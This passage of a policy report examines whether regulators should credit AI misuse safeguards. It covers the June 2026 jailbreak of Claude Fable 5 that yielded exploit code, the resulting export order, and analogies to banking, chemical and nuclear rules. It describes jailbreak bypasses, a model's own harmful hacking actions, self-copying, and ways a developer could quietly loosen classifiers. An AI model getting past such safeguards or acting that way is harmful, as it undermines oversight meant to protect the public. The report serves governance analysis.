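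### Whether a breakable safeguard deserves credit

One reading of this record is that no safeguard deserves credit, because someone has broken or will break every one. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Davies expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defenses improve, and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it". If a single failure could lead to a catastrophe, a regulator has good reason not to treat a safeguard it expects to fail as grounds for relaxing supervision.

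The jailbreak record can also be read as evidence that safeguards reduce risk by making attacks harder, even if none is perfect. Testing laboratories rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand skilled people with tools, often 15 or 30. A 30-minute rating is useful if an alarm goes off and guards arrive in ten. Similarly, an AI model's safeguards can delay attackers long enough for account monitoring to detect them and for staff to ban them and repair the filter.

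A simple model shows how the two work together. Suppose attackers need an average of T days to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer needs R days to notice and repair it. The attackers then start looking for another one, which is just as hard to find. The share of time in which a working jailbreak exists is

R ÷ (T + R).

If attackers need 90 days to find a jailbreak (T) and the developer needs 10 days to repair it (R), attackers have a working jailbreak 10% of the time. If the repair also takes 90 days, that share rises to 50%. If the safeguards are so weak that attackers need only one day, the share is 91% even when repairs take 10 days. Neither strong filters nor fast repairs provide much protection alone, and a regulator can gather evidence on both.

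Monitoring also makes the search for a jailbreak harder. If finding one takes 1,000 blocked attempts, and each has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker will lose ten accounts on average. FAR.AI's dollar figures do not include these losses, so they may understate the difficulty of attacking a developer that monitors its users well.

There is some evidence that developers can repair safeguards quickly. Anthropic took less than three weeks to respond to the bypass in June, and says its new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. But the fix targeted one known technique, and Anthropic was under unusual pressure because its models were offline.

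Developers also have to learn of a jailbreak before they can fix it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programs for outsiders to report security flaws. Anthropic has opened a program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The program does not pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement and may also tell other affected companies. It does not cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons, where an unreported weakness could be at least as dangerous.

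On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better, but only for the best-protected models in the areas where skilled people have tested them. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours and the gap between $58 and $14,000 are both real. A developer that combined safeguards of this quality with good monitoring and a record of fast repairs could reasonably ask for lighter duties on customer misuse, but not a lower designation.

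Any such credit should also expire fairly soon. Most of the evidence measures how long people need to find a jailbreak, but attackers can increasingly use AI agents to search for one. A task that takes an expert seven hours may take a group of agents a few minutes, so results from last year's human testers could greatly overstate how well the same safeguards would work today.

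## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a regulatory decision that turned on safeguards

In June 2026, the US government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw a public AI model because officials doubted its safeguards, then let the model return after Anthropic improved them. Officials used export law, so the case did not change any model's designation. The case is still a useful test of regulatory credit because Anthropic was selling the same model in two versions that differed mainly in their safeguards and customers.

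### One model, two products

Project Glasswing began in April, when Anthropic offered its new Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software infrastructure. Anthropic hoped to make similar abilities available to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Less than three months later, it thought its safeguards were reliable enough to do so.

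On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had its cyber safeguards lifted. The two products had the same price. Because they also came from the same training run, any compute trigger would have applied equally to both.

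Anthropic had good but incomplete evidence that Fable 5's safeguards worked. Outside testers in a bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, the government had already given Anthropic informal credit for its safeguards, by letting the public use a model with dangerous abilities because it was satisfied with the safeguards around them.

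### The order of June 12

The approval lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

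At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

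The reason given in the letter was the risk of diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The next day, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

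Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws found through it as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models and reports that all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. It also argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

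The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5. The government also had to consider what else the same method might unlock, since a filter that misses one forbidden request may miss a worse one. Anthropic answered that the method only reached requests that are probably harmless, which Fable blocks as a safety margin. That is plausible, but when Rasser wrote in late July, it was still unclear whether any third party had validated the claims about the jailbreak.

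On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this bypass, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. A hypothetical case illustrates its warning about the standard. If testers found a bypass this narrow after every 90 days of service, and each one took the model offline for 18 days, as this one did, the model would be unavailable for 18 days in every 108, or 17% of the time. Few hospitals or banks would build anything important on a model with that much downtime.

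It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Reuters' source says the government contacted the company on the Friday it sent the letter, and Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble. Anthropic therefore seems to have had at most a day to examine the report, reproduce the bypass and decide what to do. It had also received only verbal evidence by the time it published its statement.

Politics makes the order harder to interpret. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export control. A published standard would have protected the government as well as the company, because officials could have shown they would treat any other developer the same way.

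### Why the vetted version went down too

The Amazon report was about Fable's safeguards. Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 had no reason to bypass the cyber classifiers, because Anthropic had already lifted them. But the order covered both products, so the partners lost access to Mythos 5 because of a fault in Fable, which they were not using.

The government's stated worry about foreign intelligence services could justify restricting Mythos 5 by itself, since a spy might steal a partner's password. But that risk was just as real on June 9. Anthropic also said the order left its other models available, which would include Mythos Preview. It describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so it is hard to see what the government gained by blocking the newer model and not the older one.

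The order could also have slowed the repair of the model, because, as Rozenshtein warned, a control of this kind might keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on it. Two weeks later, the government exempted them.

It did so in a June 26 letter, which also restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer filters came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

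The decision in effect gave credit for a restricted release, which was reasonable if the main danger was a hostile customer. It did not address harmful actions by the model itself, like those in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise the following month.

The partners also had no guarantee of keeping their access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". A power company that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its control systems could lose access again without having done anything wrong.

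### What it took to get Fable back

Anthropic's main fix was the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

This result favors Anthropic, which reported it itself. It also makes the government's decision harder to understand. If the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the government penalized a well-protected model for one weakness. It may have thought that even those safeguards were not enough for a model this capable, but it has not said what would be enough.

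The 99% figure is not a standard either, because no one has said whether the government demanded it or Anthropic simply achieved it. Even a 1% failure rate can matter, because attackers can keep trying. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That would matter more than the percentage, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

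- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for its current and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

These promises would be hard to enforce fairly. They set no maximum failure rate, no deadline for repairs and no test that Anthropic must pass. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks a commitment or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter defines no criteria for reimposing them and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

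An arrangement like this may also discourage people from looking for weaknesses. The Amazon researchers did what outside testers should do, and a commercial product went offline worldwide as a result of their report. A developer that expects the same treatment has a reason to restrict outside testing or to ask testers to keep their findings private. A rule that gives credit for safeguards depends on a steady supply of such reports, so it should not make every report a threat to the product.

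### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

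OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). To support its case that the model is safe, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. It also reports that OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8.

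Nobody had publicly reported a failure of GPT-5.6's safeguards. The model was restricted because of its capability, and the government then considered whether its safeguards were good enough to lift the restriction. Developers' own frameworks follow much the same order. This order is better than approving a model and recalling it three days later, because no customer loses a tool they have started to depend on.

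But it had drawbacks too. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limit as a short-term step and asked for a repeatable process. The government still did not publish a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, so the next developer could learn little from OpenAI's experience except to talk to officials early.

### Licensing without a license

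The June 2 executive order set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Many critics think the government has created a licensing system anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that other developers will see the action against Anthropic as a threat.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, came close to confirming this. He told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). He said the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks.

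People who are usually wary of AI regulation made similar criticisms. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime" in which officials devise the standards in secret. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to satisfy it. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

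The legal basis for the June order was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's advisory opinions had long said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

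The government's best reply may be that using a model can amount to receiving it, because a foreign company could distill its abilities from the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this by comparing models to ordinary software. People can, with difficulty, reverse engineer a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

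The government still has a reasonable defense for what it did. It believed that a very capable model had a faulty safeguard, and it had no law designed for that situation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the rules for using such a power.

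Four House members from both parties asked what those rules were. In a letter of June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted. A law that let safeguards affect a model's treatment would need to answer such questions in advance.

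A regulator would also need responses between doing nothing and a shutdown. Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, with proportionate remedies. In this case, a regulator could have given Anthropic a few days to repair the classifier, told it to send a wider range of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime, and left Mythos 5 alone. If the bypass had turned out to unlock most of the model's hacking skills, withdrawing Fable 5 at once would have been much easier to justify. A severity scale like the one Anthropic has proposed could help a regulator tell the two situations apart.

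## How banking, chemical safety and nuclear rules credit risk reduction

In June 2026, the US government had to judge Fable 5's safeguards without a written rule on how much a safeguard should count. Regulators of banks, chemical plants and nuclear sites already have such rules. They mostly set an activity's class by its hazard. They give credit only for protections that should still work when something goes wrong, and they often give less than the protection's full value. AI regulators could borrow much of this structure, but its numbers come from loss records and physics that have no equivalent in AI.

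### Collateral

A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks need. The amount depends on the size of each loan and its risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier borrowers. For a loan with a risk weight of 100%, the basic requirement is 8% of the loan.

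A borrower can pledge collateral, which the bank may sell if the borrower defaults. Collateral does not make the borrower any more reliable. Under the main method in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the bank therefore keeps the borrower's risk weight and applies it to a smaller amount:

E* = max(0, E(1 + He) − C(1 − Hc − Hfx))

E is what the borrower owes, C is the value of the collateral, and E* is the amount that still needs capital. The three H terms are "haircuts", or discounts for the chance that prices move before the bank can sell the collateral. The term He adjusts the loan, Hc adjusts the collateral, and Hfx applies if the two are in different currencies.

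Suppose a bank lends 100 in cash against foreign-currency government bonds worth 80, and the two sides update the collateral daily as prices change. Cash needs no adjustment, so He is 0. If the bonds are rated BB, the haircut on the collateral (Hc) is 15%, and the haircut for the currency mismatch (Hfx) is 8%.

100 − 80 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.08) = 100 − 61.6 = 38.4

At a risk weight of 100%, the capital requirement falls from 8 to about 3.1. Without the discounts, it would have fallen to 1.6.

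These discounts assume that the bank can sell the bonds within ten business days. For ordinary secured loans, the Basel Committee assumes 20 days, which raises the discounts by a factor of √2 and leaves 46.0. If the bank also revalues the bonds only every 20 business days, the discounts nearly double from their ten-day level, leaving 56.3. A bank therefore gets less credit for the same bonds if it revalues them less often.

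The discounts vary with the quality of the collateral. Cash in the same currency has no discount, gold and shares in a main stock index have a 20% discount, and a company's BB bonds do not count as collateral. The version of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* that took effect in 2019 let banks estimate their own discounts if they met certain criteria. The later version removes that option, so the regulator sets the discount for each kind of collateral.

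Banks can choose a simpler method, in which the collateral's risk weight replaces the borrower's for the part of the loan that the collateral covers. This is closer to moving the loan into a lighter class. But the new weight usually can't be below 20%, however good the collateral is.

Under either method, the bank has to meet several conditions:

- It must have a legally enforceable right to the collateral and be able to sell it promptly after a default.
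- The collateral must not lose value for the same reasons that the borrower gets into trouble, so the borrower's own shares do not count.
- The bank cannot count the same protection twice.
- If the protection may expire before the loan does, the bank gets only partial credit or none.

If the protection is a guarantee from another company, that company must not be allowed to cancel it unilaterally. A misuse classifier would fail this condition today because its developer can switch it off at any time.

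The Basel standards bind banks only once a country adopts them. The version of the collateral chapter due to take effect in November 2028 keeps the formula. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that US regulators issued new proposals in March to replace those of 2023. Bautzer and Wilkes noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the new version set no deadline for implementation.

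### Insurance and loss records

Banks also need capital for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, hacking, failed systems and human error. This part of banking is the most like AI safety because the danger comes from the company's own processes.

Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank could use its own model to calculate its capital requirement for operational risk, with its supervisor's approval. Insurance could reduce that requirement by up to 20%. A bank with a €500 million requirement could deduct at most €100 million, even if it had insured itself against every kind of loss.

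The insurer needed a rating of at least A and had to give 90 days' notice before canceling. The credit shrank during the policy's last year and reached zero when 90 days were left. Banks also had to apply a discount for the chance that the insurer would not pay.

The whole approach has since ended, including the insurance credit. Better Regulation's *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2020) gives the approach's last day as December 31, 2022. National rules can take longer to change. A Federal Reserve rule still had conditions for insurance credit in May 2025, according to the copy on CustomsMobile.

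The replacement, in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, does not let banks use their own models. Insurance helps only by reducing a bank's recorded losses, and only after the insurer has paid. The requirement starts from a measure of the bank's income, and a multiplier then adjusts it for the bank's losses over the past ten years:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

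B is the starting requirement and L is 15 times the bank's average annual loss. For a bank whose income measure is €35 billion, B is €5.37 billion. If L is half of B, the multiplier is 0.83 and the requirement falls to about €4.5 billion. With no losses at all, the multiplier would be 0.54, so the requirement would still be more than half of B.

A bank without five years of good-quality loss data gets no reduction. National supervisors can also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank, which removes the credit for a good record. The Basel Committee has thus moved from crediting protection that a bank expects to work to crediting the bank's past results. An AI regulator could similarly wait for a developer to build up a record before lightening the developer's duties.

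### When banks estimate their own risk

Banks can also use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates affect how much capital the banks must hold. A bank that reports lower risk can lend more with the same capital.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans to study what happened when Germany introduced model-based regulation. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those that stood to gain more underreported it more. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

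In an earlier working paper, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. With an error of this size, a bank that expected 100 of 10,000 borrowers to default would see 150 to 200 default. Another draft of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the new system had lower risk weights but higher default and loss rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier.

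This is some of the best evidence against giving AI developers credit for their own low estimates of their models' residual risk. Supervisors approved the banks' models, and defaults eventually revealed the errors. An AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would be much harder to check, and the developer would have a similar reason to choose favorable assumptions. The study covers only German banks, but the incentive it describes also exists elsewhere.

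### Passive protection at chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program covers plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. It sorts their processes into three classes, and Program 1 has the lightest duties. According to EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed*, a process can qualify for Program 1 only if its worst-case release would not affect any public receptor, such as a home or a school.

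In the worst-case scenario for a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest vessel releases all its contents over ten minutes. A tank holding 20,000 kilograms would release 2,000 kilograms a minute "unless passive mitigation systems are in place", according to the rule text that CustomsMobile listed as current in February 2026.

Passive measures, in the definition J. J. Keller reproduces, reduce the hazard "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". Examples are blast walls and dikes, the low walls around a tank that contain a spill. If a building around the tank would hold back half the gas, the operator could use a release rate of 1,000 kilograms a minute. A water spray that removed the same amount would not count, because it needs a pump.

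A dike's effect depends on the physics of the spill. Under EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration*, if a dike would hold the spilled liquid in a pool more than one centimeter deep, the operator can calculate how fast the pool would evaporate instead of assuming that it all becomes gas within ten minutes.

The EPA counts one kind of protection that depends on people. *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* says the operator can count rules that limit how much a vessel holds. If a rule required the 20,000-kilogram tank to stay half empty, the worst case would start from 10,000 kilograms. Someone could still overfill the tank, but as long as people follow the rule, there is less gas to escape. The South Carolina regulator SCDHEC confirms that a worst-case analysis may include only these controls and passive protections.

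Under chemical safety rules, a protection can put a process in a lighter class only if it limits the amount of the chemical or works without anyone's help. An AI developer seeking similar treatment would have to show that the model itself lacks dangerous capabilities, since classifiers and account checks need servers and staff.

Operators in the two higher classes must also analyze more realistic accident scenarios to help emergency services plan. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Alternative release scenario analysis*, these scenarios may include active systems as well as passive ones, if the systems would survive the event that caused the release and still work. A water spray therefore counts here unless the explosion that broke the tank would also break the spray's pipes. By the same test, a misuse classifier could count as a safeguard when a customer asks for help with a weapon, but not when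 someone steals the model's weights.

### Nuclear sites

The US Department of Energy (DOE) classifies its nuclear facilities by the harm they could do if their safety systems failed. Its standard, *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (DOE-STD-1027, 2018), has three categories. Category 1 facilities could cause significant harm outside the site, Category 2 facilities could cause it across the site, and Category 3 facilities could cause it only close to the facility. DOE lists the standard, with a January 2019 change notice, as current.

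The operator first takes an inventory of the facility's radioactive materials. Each material has a threshold quantity for each category. For Category 2, the threshold is the amount that would give a person just under 300 meters away a dose of 1 rem, a unit of radiation exposure. The operator divides the amount of each material by its threshold and adds up the results. If the total is at least 1, the facility is in the category. For example, a facility with 60% of the threshold for one material and 50% for another scores 1.1, so it is included.

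The operator can then try to show that the inventory overstates the danger. For Category 2, the standard assumes that a thousandth of an ordinary powder or solid would get into the air. If analysis showed that at most a ten-thousandth of the material in solid metal parts could do so, the thresholds would rise tenfold and the score would fall to 0.11. The operator may consider only the material's quantity, form and location, how easily it spreads, and the energy available to spread it, and must assume that the safety controls are absent.

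This closely resembles the EU's procedure for AI models, in which a developer can contest its model's class with evidence about capability but not about mitigations. The Department of Energy takes the same approach to nuclear criticality, an accidental chain reaction. To rule out criticality, the operator may rely on the material's chemistry, physics and distribution, and on limits on what may enter the facility, but not on engineered controls. The entry limits are treated much as a limit on a chemical plant's tanks is.

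The standard has exceptions for some tested containers. An operator can usually leave radioactive material out of the inventory if it is in a sealed source that meets set standards for surviving heat and impact, or in a certified shipping package that stays closed. The exclusion for a sealed source lasts only while the source still meets those standards. The operator must keep records to prove this and have procedures for leaks, which may include recategorizing the facility. If an accident at the site could be worse than the container's design allows for, the operator must show that the container would survive it.

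Experts can disagree about a facility's category even when they understand the physics well. According to the Department of Energy, an outside safety board reviewed the three methods the department allowed its contractors to use and found problems with them. In 2021, the board recommended dropping one method it considered technically unjustified. It also asked the department to make sure that the changes in method had not put any facilities in the wrong category.

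The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, takes safety systems into account when it sets emergency planning duties. Large reactors generally have an emergency planning zone with a radius of about ten miles, where the authorities must be ready to protect people from a radioactive cloud. The NRC (2023) issued a rule that created an alternative for small modular reactors and other new designs. eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors* shows that the rule, 10 CFR 50.160, was in force in July 2026.

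Under this alternative, the emergency planning zone must cover the area where people could receive more than 1 rem within 96 hours of a release and would need prompt protection. Its size depends on how likely accidents are and how much material they would release, so a safer reactor design can justify a smaller zone. If the zone ends at the site boundary, the operator can avoid much of the planning for the surrounding area.

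The NRC also requires the operator to demonstrate an effective emergency response in drills and exercises, and to analyze hazards at neighboring facilities that could interfere with its emergency plan. Microgrid Knowledge's *NRC Changes Emergency Planning Rules for Future Small Nuclear Reactors* notes that the rule excludes light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, that produce more than 1,000 megawatts of heat. These reactors cannot use the rule however good their safety systems are.

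The smaller zone is an example of credit against duties. The reactor still needs a license and remains under NRC supervision, but the operator has less planning to do because it has shown that an accident would affect a smaller area.

### The common pattern

| Rule | Starting point | Protections that count | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, collateral | The loan and the borrower's risk weight | Assets that the bank can seize and sell | Discounts set by the regulator |
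| Basel, operational risk, until the end of 2022 | The bank's own model | Insurance | No more than 20% off |
| EPA, worst case | The contents of the largest vessel | Passive measures and limits on quantity | Nothing that needs power or people during the release |
| EPA, alternative scenarios | A more realistic accident | Passive and active measures | They must survive the accident |
| Department of Energy | An unmitigated release | Tested containers and physical separation | Continuing proof that a container is sound |
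| NRC, small reactors | The area that a release could affect | Anything that makes a release less likely or smaller | Regular drills, and no large light-water reactors |

All these regulators give some credit for protection, so it would be wrong to cite them as support for ignoring safeguards. But they are much stricter when the credit would change a class than when it would only reduce a duty. A dike or a sealed container can lower a class because it goes on working if the staff leave and the power fails. The NRC counts active safety systems too, but for the size of an emergency zone. (US air-pollution permits are more generous, since a factory's filters can affect its class if their use is legally enforceable.)

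Most AI safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring, are active in this sense. Refusal training would fail the durability test for a sealed source because further training can remove it, although it looks passive because it is in the weights. Filtering the training data is the AI safeguard most similar to a passive one such as a dike.

The discounts and caps are meant to allow for error in the regulator's judgment. If a bank's collateral turns out to be worth 20% less than expected, a 23% discount covers the loss. A rule that gives a safeguard either full credit or none has no such margin.

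### Where the comparison fails

The banking rules depend on a long record of defaults and market crashes, so a regulator can estimate how far the price of a bond might fall in ten days. The most capable AI models are often only months old, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a discount.

It would take a very long time to show from a track record alone that an AI model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Basel Committee required banks' operational-risk models to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Suppose a regulator set a similar standard for AI and wanted 95% confidence that a model had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Twenty models with three clean years each would only show that the chance was below about 5% a year, even assuming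 that the models are alike and their failures independent.

Regulators can collect data faster on smaller events, such as successful jailbreaks, and on how long a developer takes to repair a filter. This data helps them decide how often to inspect a developer. Estimating how many minor jailbreaks correspond to one disaster is much harder, because the few attackers who could cause a disaster may behave very differently from the rest.

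Chemical and nuclear regulators need accident records less because they understand the physics. An engineer can calculate in advance how much liquid a dike will hold. No comparable formula exists for how many people a model would help to build a weapon, or for how much a classifier would reduce that number.

Physical hazards also differ from AI misuse because a chemical spill doesn't adapt to the barrier around it, while people can search for ways past an AI model's safeguards and share them online. Under the Department of Energy's standard, analysts consider a wide range of motives for human error, but only those "short of intent to cause harm". Deliberate attacks on nuclear sites are mainly handled under separate security rules. Deliberate attack is the main scenario for AI misuse, so a test against accidents would leave out most of the problem. Banking is a closer comparison here, because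 banks responded to the capital rules by finding ways to report less risk.

Protections for AI may also fail together. If a refusal-trained model and a classifier each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, only 1% of these requests get past both. But a jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past one may also get past the other, and in the worst case 10% get through. Bank regulators handle a similar problem by rejecting collateral that loses value when the borrower is in trouble. An AI regulator would need to test safeguards against attackers who try to defeat all of them at once.

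Bank capital also covers losses after they happen, which AI safeguards do not, so a bank with too little protection on one loan can still survive the default. If a regulator gives an AI developer too much credit for its safeguards, no similar reserve can undo a mass-casualty attack. Regulators therefore have reason to be more cautious than the Basel rules are, particularly about biological weapons.

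Finally, a tank or a reactor can release no more hazardous material than it holds, and a gas cloud gets thinner as it spreads. A regulator can therefore limit the danger from a chemical by limiting how much of it a plant holds. Limiting the number of copies of an AI model would not give the same protection, because the model might copy itself, and a thief who takes one copy of the weights can make as many equally capable copies as there are computers to run them.

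## Preventing safeguards from being weakened after a lighter designation

A developer whose model gets a lighter designation because of its safeguards can weaken them afterward, and people outside the company may not notice. The regulator can't simply forbid changes, because some are improvements, such as adjusting a filter to block fewer harmless requests. It needs a way to distinguish these from changes that weaken the safeguards, and the two can look the same to outsiders.

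### Why a rollback is easy

A misuse classifier typically scores how dangerous each request looks, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. An engineer can weaken this safeguard in an afternoon by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, without retraining or renaming the model.

A developer could also weaken safeguards in less obvious ways. SC Media reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 work in two stages, with a check of the model's internal signals followed by a classifier. A developer could loosen a system like this by sending less traffic to the second stage, exempting a large customer, keeping logs for less time, or passing blocked requests to a more capable fallback model.

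Users are much more likely to notice a stricter filter than a looser one. When Fable 5 came back in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group took a day to find the cause, a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had loosened the classifier instead, customers would have received better answers and had no reason to complain.

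Safeguards also make a product look worse next to its rivals. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but they scored 60.9% and 55.8% respectively on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened, although paddo points out that none of the tasks concerned cybersecurity. A developer could recover the roughly five points by relaxing a filter.

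Customers and competitors add to the pressure to weaken safeguards. A company's accounts show lost customers but not the attacks that a filter prevented. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that developers may now need to address customers' concerns with each release, as well as offer a smarter model. According to Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026), critics argued during the June shutdown that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model.

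### The August biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It believed the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and a very broad filter let the company release the model weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was working to reduce false alarms "as quickly as we can".

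On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests had dropped by about 85%. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results, study biology or do clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional researchers could not use it for much of their work.

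The change seems mostly to have made the classifier more accurate. Anthropic retrained it rather than just moving a threshold, and kept the most dangerous subjects off limits. But in its announcement, Anthropic did not report how many dangerous requests the new classifier missed. It said only that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

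The 85% figure doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the old classifier stopped 10,000 biology requests a day, ten of them dangerous. After an 85% drop, the new one would stop 1,500. The percentage would be the same whether those included all ten dangerous requests or only two. In September, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That is more reassuring than a reduction in all biology fallbacks, but it still doesn't measure missed attacks.

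### What Fable 5.1 allows

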